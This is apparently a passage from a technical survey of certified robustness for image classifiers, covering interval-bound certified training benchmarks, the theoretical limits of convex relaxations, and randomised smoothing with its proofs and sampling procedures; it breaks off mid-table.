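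A faster version averages gradients at two perturbed sets of weights. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, it reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. Training with tight relaxations can therefore produce better networks at small radii. But DeepPoly needs too much compute to train the 17-million-parameter CNN7, on which MTL-IBP reaches over 64% certified accuracy, so for now using the larger network improves certified accuracy more than using the tighter bounds.

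### CTBENCH: comparing the methods on equal terms

Papers on certified training often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, which had used different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put all the main methods into one code library and trained CNN7 with each. They tuned the settings systematically, used the same complete verifier for every method and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

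| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
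| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At 2/255, the unsound losses greatly improve both clean and certified accuracy. MTL-IBP beats IBP by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 points in certified accuracy. The lead in certified accuracy was more than 10 points in the published results, but IBP gained more than MTL-IBP from the fairer treatment. At 8/255, MTL-IBP leads by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy but by almost 6 points in clean accuracy.

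### The 2026 Pareto study

Each CTBENCH result is a single point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Researchers can usually raise clean accuracy by accepting lower certified accuracy, so a comparison of single points depends on how each method was tuned to balance the two. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, which contain the configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without being worse on the other.

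IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each had three automated configuration searches per benchmark, with 100 trials in each search. Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too much computation, so the searches used fast incomplete methods, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best configurations.

The older methods performed much better than their published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one CROWN-IBP configuration reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, up from 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBENCH. The newer methods also improved. SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11%, and one MTL-IBP configuration had the highest certified accuracy, 64.54%, with 79.87% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP rose to 39.75% and 30.67%.

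Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual change in κ, which Gowal and colleagues had used in 2018 but later work on IBP and CROWN-IBP had dropped. In the search, keeping substantial weight on the ordinary loss gave a better trade-off. Longer warm-up phases and a training radius larger than the test radius also mattered, and the best values depended on one another.

At 8/255, the four methods perform almost equally well. All of them contribute to the combined front, and plain IBP is among the best choices when clean accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The small rise in certified accuracy, from 32.04% with IBP training in 2018 to 35.41% for the best CTBENCH result, supports this conclusion.

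Their study also shows that published results are too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at accuracy on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. The resulting front was worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, though training on fewer images may account for some of the difference. The individual certificates remain valid, because each one is a proof about a particular image, but the published results overstate the share of new images that could be expected to be both classified correctly and certified.

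### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation, training a "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 88.23%, but branch and bound could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, which is similar to MTL-IBP but mixes logit differences instead of losses. CC-Dist also penalises differences between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty combines the student's values on an attacked image with its IBP bounds, and compares the result with the teacher's values on the clean image. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The gains on TinyImageNet were similar, at 2.6 points for clean accuracy and 1.2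 for certified accuracy.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher only in the attack half of the loss. Their method, AD-CERT, is the same as MTL-IBP except that the student's target on an attacked image is the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image instead of the correct label. AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255. The CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition scores higher on both.

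When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. Those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, however, and CC-Dist did much better in De Palma's own experiments, so tuning probably explains much of the gap. Tuning also makes it hard to tell how much the teacher helps. Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with the CTBENCH results, but on TinyImageNet its certified accuracy of 28.19% is below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues got from MTL-IBP without a teacher. Their SABR configuration at 2/255 is also within half a point of CC-Dist on both measures.

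Distillation makes little difference to certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255, where CC-Dist averages 35.05% and AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at the same radius and 54.84% clean accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at radii this large.

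## What limits interval certificates as networks and perturbations grow

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has barely risen since 2018, and there are three possible obstacles. A network that is both accurate and easy to certify with IBP might not exist. If one exists, its bounds might grow so fast from layer to layer that training cannot keep them tight. Even with a good network, a verifier more precise than IBP might run out of time.

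### What an interval-certifiable network can express

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different interval bounds. Consider a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these formulas compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the first formula within [−1, 2] because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. It bounds the second within [0, 1], which is exact.

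Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that every continuous function has a network that suits IBP almost perfectly. Let f be continuous on a closed, bounded region, and let l and u be its true minimum and maximum over a box B. For any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network n whose IBP bounds n♯(B) satisfy

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

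for every box B in the region. IBP on this network therefore comes within δ of the exact range of f.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Clipping keeps the IBP bounds for a slice from exceeding its height. On any box, most slices are completely full or completely empty, and IBP bounds those exactly. At most two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum are uncertain, which limits the error to δ at each end.

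These small networks are made of bumps placed on a grid. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a grid with only two cells per side has about 10^925 cells. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists but gives no practical way to train one. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions and showed that no efficient general construction exists.

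A later result seems to contradict the theorem. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. It proves that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours.

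The function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1. But when it is written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), its IBP lower bound at radius r around zero is 1 − 2r, so IBP certifies the middle point only for r below 0.5.

Other networks do better, but no network lets IBP certify the middle point at every radius below 1. A network that did would have to output exactly zero at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some box strictly between them include that output. The bounds for a box between −1 and 1 would therefore include zero, so IBP could not certify the middle point at any radius large enough to cover that box.

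The two theorems are consistent because the first allows a small error δ. Applied to 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01, it gives a network with an IBP lower bound of at least 0.99 − r around zero, which certifies every radius r below 0.99. A smaller δ gives a different network that certifies radii closer to 1. But the true margin, 1 − r, shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, so the error of any one network eventually exceeds it.

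The impossibility theorem has little bearing on benchmarks, because they use one fixed radius. As long as the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not touch, a continuous function can separate them with some margin, and the 2019 theorem guarantees a network that IBP certifies on all of them. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for low certified accuracy, but this argument suggests other causes. Baader and colleagues suggest that the network may be too small or that training may fail to find the right weights. A network can also be certifiable on its training images but not on new ones.

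A more practical limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. They show that IBP cannot certify such a network at all of the points with radius α, for any α up to 1, once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is 25 points for a radius of 0.1. Without the IBP requirement, a single hidden layer can robustly classify any number of points. Interval certificates can therefore require extra layers, even though extra layers tend to loosen the bounds.

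### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise linear functions, the kind ReLU networks compute, have a network with exact bounds on every box. The table covers functions of one variable, and "open" marks questions unresolved at the time. The triangle relaxation uses the smallest convex region around each ReLU's graph, and multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs jointly.

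| Relaxation | Always rising or always falling | Convex | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

With two or more variables, every relaxation that handles ReLUs one at a time fails to give exact bounds, even for a function as simple as max(x, y). One network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the upper line of the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The output is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A multi-neuron relaxation can also use the fact that ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which lowers the bound on the output to exactly 1.

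Multi-neuron relaxations are not exact for every network either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example whose first layers map a square of inputs to a region with two arms, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both ends also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which these layers never output. The remaining layers take a point (u₁, u₂) and compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is at least 1 on the region but 0 at the midpoint, so no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer makes the error as large as desired.

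Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, Mao and colleagues insert identity layers between the two halves of the example to construct a network on which the relaxation fails. This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which allows the network to be chosen to suit the verifier, although in practice a verifier normally has to work on whatever network it is given.

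Branch and bound avoids the barrier by splitting the problem into pieces. In the worst case, it needs no more pieces with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in some cases exponentially fewer. But the tighter relaxation takes more computation to bound each piece.

### How fast the bounds grow with depth

The earlier example of a layer with 500 inputs and random weights is one case of a general rule. If a layer has n inputs and its weights are normally distributed with variance 2/n, the average absolute weight is 2/√(πn), so a box with radius r on every side comes out with an average radius of

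n · 2/√(πn) · r = 2√(n/π) · r ≈ 1.13√n · r.

For n = 256, the layer makes the box about 18 times as wide. The ReLU roughly halves that, so the width grows by a factor of about 9 per layer, or more than 3 billion over ten layers.

Some of this growth may be real, because a network can amplify small changes. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, separate real growth from the looseness IBP adds with a measure called propagation tightness. It is the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means IBP is exact. In the earlier two-unit example with ε = 0.1, the true range was half as wide as the IBP range, so tightness is 0.5.

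For two linear layers with random weights and n units between them, tightness (the width of the true output box divided by that of the IBP box) is about √(π/(2n)). The exact calculation multiplies the two weight matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel, whereas IBP takes absolute values before multiplying. With n = 500, tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP box is 18 times as wide as necessary. In a deeper linear network with L layers, tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers with 500 units each give a box at least about 5,700 times too wide. Rescaling the initial weights does not help, because it shrinks the true box and the IBP box by the same factor.

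Training changes these values greatly. The table shows tightness, clean accuracy and certified accuracy for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a light penalty based on interval bounds, and its accuracies come from earlier work.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean / certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
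| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the methods with looser bounds certify more images, because a precise verifier can make up for the looseness. At 8/255, the two methods with nearly exact interval bounds certify more than IBP-R, but their clean accuracy is lower.

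High tightness reduces accuracy because it restricts the weights. For IBP to be exact on a two-layer linear network, every path from a given input to a given output must push that output in the same direction. If the network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, its combined weight matrix has 100 entries, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely, and those determine the other 81.

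A recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step, and its interval boxes can also grow while the true states settle. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show this in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

### Why width helps more than depth

At initialisation, tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as 1/√n with width n. Training therefore has less looseness to undo in a wide network than in a deep one. Mao and colleagues tested this with IBP training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers in networks with 3 to 13 layers, then fell. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising that share, though by less each time.

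Narrow layers can also widen the box. Suppose the data vary in only 100 directions, at random angles to the axes of a much larger input space. A layer with 100 units can compress the data, and the next layer can restore them perfectly. But IBP makes a box about 64 times as wide after both layers, and even the smallest box that contains every possible output is about 8 times as wide as the original. A layer as wide as the input can copy every value, which keeps the box the same size.

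The gains in certified accuracy on test images are small. Doubling the network's width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. With plain IBP training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

Wider networks also take longer to verify. The CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition, which has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, is a standard CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of only 60.28% for a wider version, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, more than twice as many as for the standard network. The wider network's true worst-case accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network, so these results do not show which one is more robust.

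### How large the certified networks are

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train and certify a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, the network classified 6.13% of test images correctly with a certificate, a verified error of 93.87%. In the 2026 Pareto study described earlier, certified accuracy at this radius reached 30.67% on TinyImageNet, which has images of the same size but 200 classes instead of 1,000.

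The annual VNN-COMP competition shows which networks verifiers are now expected to handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the table lists some of the networks used that year.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks |
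|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs change, so a verifier can split those ranges directly. VGG-16 is the largest network for which the competition report gives a size, but some of its 18 tasks allow only one pixel to change. Eighteen tasks are also far too few to give a certified accuracy for the network.

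The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, is harder to bound than a ReLU, so the designers used only two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The two networks have clean accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21%, and the perturbation radius is only 1/255. The benchmark leaves out images on which an attack succeeds and images that a simple CROWN-style method can certify, so its results do not give a certified accuracy either.

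Most of the competition's proofs depend on branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN-style bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, the winner. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines plain IBP with input splitting, produced 254. Both entered fewer benchmarks than α,β-CROWN, so these totals somewhat exaggerate the difference.

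Mao and colleagues note in CTBENCH that the running time of the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size. On the six networks built for the competition's certified-training benchmark, 2,994 of 60,000 cases were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, or almost 35 days of running time for those cases alone, even though training had made the networks easier to verify.

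## How randomised smoothing certifies a prediction

Bounding a network layer by layer gets harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running the network, called the base classifier, on noisy copies of the input and certifying the majority vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base classifier itself. It comes from the noise and the vote, so certification doesn't require analysing the network's weights.

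### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Let f be the base classifier, which returns a class for any input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ξ) = c), with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here N(0, σ²I) means that every coordinate receives independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On images with values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, because it typically changes a colour value by about half the full range.

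Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before g's answer can change. Suppose f gives class A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and gives each other class to at most a share pB. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability back to the threshold t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

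The other classes share at most 1 − pA of the votes between them, so 1 − pA is always a valid choice for pB. The formula then simplifies to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA),

which is the form most work uses. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16. It falls to 0.64 at pA = 0.9 and to zero at pA = 0.5.

The simpler form certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the votes, even if it is well ahead of every rival. The two-class formula can still give a positive radius in that case, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. With vote shares of 0.45 for the top class and 0.2 for the runner-up, and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18.

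### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

We start with the simpler form and suppose an attacker shifts the input from x to x + v. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of x + v form an identical cloud centred on x + v. Let S be the region of input space where f answers A. We know that S contains at least a share pA of the original cloud, and we need to show that it contains more than half of the shifted one.

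Nothing else is known about S, so the proof looks for the worst region it could be. Each point z has a probability density under both clouds, and the ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

exp( v · (z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio grows steadily in the direction of v. To hold a share pA of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one, S should consist of all points whose ratio is below some threshold. These points form a half-space, the part of the input space on one side of a flat boundary, which here is perpendicular to v.

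The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that no region with the same share of the original cloud has a smaller share of the shifted cloud than the half-space. Any other such region must leave out part of the half-space and include an equal share of the original cloud from beyond the boundary. Points beyond the boundary have higher ratios of shifted to original density, so this exchange can only increase the region's share of the shifted cloud.

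The half-space's share is easy to compute because only the noise along v matters, and that is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to hold exactly a share pA of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After a shift of length r towards the boundary, A's share of the vote is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

The worst-case share is more than one half exactly when the shift r is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the worst-case share falls to 0.91 after a shift of 0.5, to 0.63 after a shift of 1, and to one half at 1.16.

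For the two-class formula, the same argument also bounds the rival's share from above. In the worst case, the rival's region is a half-space in the direction of the perturbation, and its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A remains the prediction as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, and solving for r gives the theorem.

The formula does not include the number of input coordinates, d, although d strongly affects the size of the noise. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, describe Gaussian noise in many dimensions as roughly uniform on a sphere of radius σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, that radius is about 28, far more than the certified radius of 1.16. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along the attacker's chosen direction is only 0.5.

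### A second proof, from the slope of the vote

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reach the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by treating it as a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to A. The base classifier jumps from one class to another, but p changes smoothly, because a small shift of the input barely changes the cloud. In a direction u of length 1, the slope of p is

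(1/σ) · E[ 1{f(x + σZ) = A} · (Z · u) ],

where Z is standard normal noise and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a vote for A and 0 otherwise. Votes for A from copies displaced along u increase the slope, and votes from copies displaced the other way reduce it. For a given p, the slope is therefore greatest when A wins exactly the copies displaced furthest along u, which is again a half-space. Its value is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

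This maximum slope depends on how one-sided the vote is, falling from about 0.40/σ when p is 0.5 to about 0.027/σ when p is 0.99. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p removes this dependence, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the factor φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) in the maximum slope. Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. A shift of length r lowers A's transformed value by at most r/σ and raises a rival's by at most r/σ, so the two values cannot be equal while r is less than R.

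Working with p directly gives much weaker certificates. Salman and colleagues prove a simpler lemma, that p has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. This bound certifies a radius of at most 0.63σ, even if the vote is unanimous. The best possible constant is half as large, which raises the limit to only 1.25σ.

The slope argument is also easier to extend. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses it to allow noise levels that vary between inputs, provided that the level stays constant around each certified input.

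### Why the theorem needs no knowledge of the network

Both proofs use the exact distribution of the noise, which the certifier chooses, and make no assumption about the base classifier f. It can have any size, architecture or activation function, and can even behave randomly. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model available only through an online interface, whereas an interval certificate requires every weight and a bounding rule for every operation.

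The certificate applies to g, however, and not to f. A user who runs the network once on the original image gets no guarantee.

No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues prove this by taking the half-space construction as the base classifier. It produces exactly the observed shares, and any shift longer than R in the right direction changes its vote. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no predictions, and R computed from exact vote shares equals the distance to the decision boundary.

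For other networks, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Suppose a classifier with one input outputs "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else, and σ is 1. At zero, 54% of the noisy copies are classified as "yes", so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input away from zero only increases the share of "yes" votes, so the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" everywhere. The certificate is still only 0.1 because it depends only on the vote share at zero, and a half-space classifier with the same share would lose its "yes" majority after a shift of 0.1.

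### From votes to a certificate

The exact vote shares of a neural network are out of reach, so the certifier estimates them by sampling. The standard procedure from Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger set of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
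3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 draws new samples because the class that wins the small vote in step 1 may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure usually abstains. The probability of a false certificate is still at most α, because the bound in step 3 is valid for any class chosen before the second sample.

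The bound in step 3 is usually a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. At σ = 0.5, about 99,100 matching votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.99 and a radius of 1.16. If 991 out of 1,000 votes match, the share is the same, but the bound is only about 0.978 and the radius falls to 1.00.

Certification is slow because each vote requires a full run of the network. In 2019, certifying one image on one graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still describe tens of thousands of runs per input as typical.

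If a test narrowly fails to certify a prediction, the certifier cannot just add samples, because the first test has already used up the permitted error α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which give bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size. The certifier can then stop as soon as it is clear whether the prediction can be certified at a chosen radius, sometimes after only a few samples, or continue past 100,000.

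One approach reduces computation by weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the large vote with a quick test tuned on held-out images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images with 2,000 runs per image, while 56.11% passed the quick test with 51 runs, 50 of them used to choose the label. The usual α applies to each image separately, but the quick test's 5% error limit is an average over future images, so particular images or whole classes can have a much higher error rate.

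### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the true share is 1. If all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is α^(1/n), so the certified radius is at most

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the lower bound is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.81σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5. Larger radii soon require an impractical number of samples, as the table shows for α = 0.001.

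| Radius | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy against radius fall suddenly to zero at the right-hand end. Voráček reduces this drop with a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is never more conservative than any other valid bound. At the ceiling, however, with 100,000 unanimous votes, the median radius rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Certifying much larger radii requires either more noise, which makes images harder to classify, or vastly more samples.

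### Making predictions, and when to abstain

A deployed smoothed classifier also has to estimate g by sampling, but it needs far fewer votes to predict a class than to certify a large radius. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues compares the two most common classes and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, it makes a prediction at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34.

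On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that g would have misclassified, so using only 100 votes reduced accuracy only slightly. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds.

An attacker can make the classifier abstain without breaking the certificate. Near the edge of the certified ball, the correct class may have barely more than half of the votes. The ideal smoothed classifier still returns that class, but a finite vote will often be too close to determine the winner confidently, so the classifier abstains. An application that needs an answer every time has to certify a larger margin than a bare majority.

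The noise must also be unpredictable. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and the clean image but not the noise, which the system draws again for every query. If the attacker knew the noise in advance, they could search for a change to the image that makes the network misclassify those particular noisy copies, and the bound on the error probability would no longer apply.

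### Mistakes in counting the votes

The two-class formula often gives a larger radius, but its statistics are easy to get wrong because the certifier uses the same votes to identify the runner-up class and to compute an upper bound on its share. Delattre and colleagues show with a counterexample that splitting the permitted error α between just two bounds, as earlier work had done, is not valid. Dividing α among all the classes is safe, but on ImageNet each of the 1,000 bounds then gets only a thousandth of it. Their method uses a preliminary sample to group the rarer classes, which leaves fewer bounds to compute.

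Discarding uncertain votes causes a more serious error. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) finds this error in both the proof and the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that ignores low-confidence predictions. The code puts the winner's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula, but the theorem requires the winner's share of the whole noise distribution.

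Suppose a filter keeps 40% of the noisy copies, and 99% of those vote for A. Using 0.99 in the simpler formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. But A's share of all the copies is 0.396, and its rivals' share is at most 0.004. With these shares, the two-class formula gives a valid radius of only 0.60, before any allowance for sampling error.

### From differential privacy to ImageNet

Researchers had tried noise as a defence before Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved the first guarantee for it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much a randomised computation can reveal about any one record in a database. Changing one record can raise the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. Here ε measures privacy loss, not a perturbation radius.

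Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds noise to the image or to an early layer, and calibrates the noise so that the privacy guarantee covers every perturbation up to a given size. Any computation on the noisy values inherits the guarantee, so the rest of the network can be arbitrary. If A_k is the network's randomised score for class k, between 0 and 1, then its average obeys

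E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x + v)] + δ

for every allowed perturbation v. The same inequality with x and x + v exchanged limits how much a rival's average score can rise. The prediction is certified if

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[Aᵢ(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

for every other class i. PixelDP estimates the averages by sampling, much as later methods do.

PixelDP produced the first certified results for a full-sized ImageNet network. It certified 60% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, with clean accuracy 8.5 percentage points below the original network's 77.5%. But the privacy inequalities are loose. For vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 with σ = 0.5, they give a radius of about 0.28, compared with 1.16 from the Neyman–Pearson argument. Newer definitions of privacy have closed this gap. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates the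 Neyman–Pearson certificate in terms of f-DP, a version of differential privacy based on hypothesis tests.

Cohen and colleagues used their tighter theorem to certify ImageNet classifiers at much larger radii. They trained one ResNet-50 per noise level on noisy images, because a network that has seen only clean images may classify noisy ones poorly. Later work often removes the noise with a denoising model instead. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 test images.

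| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
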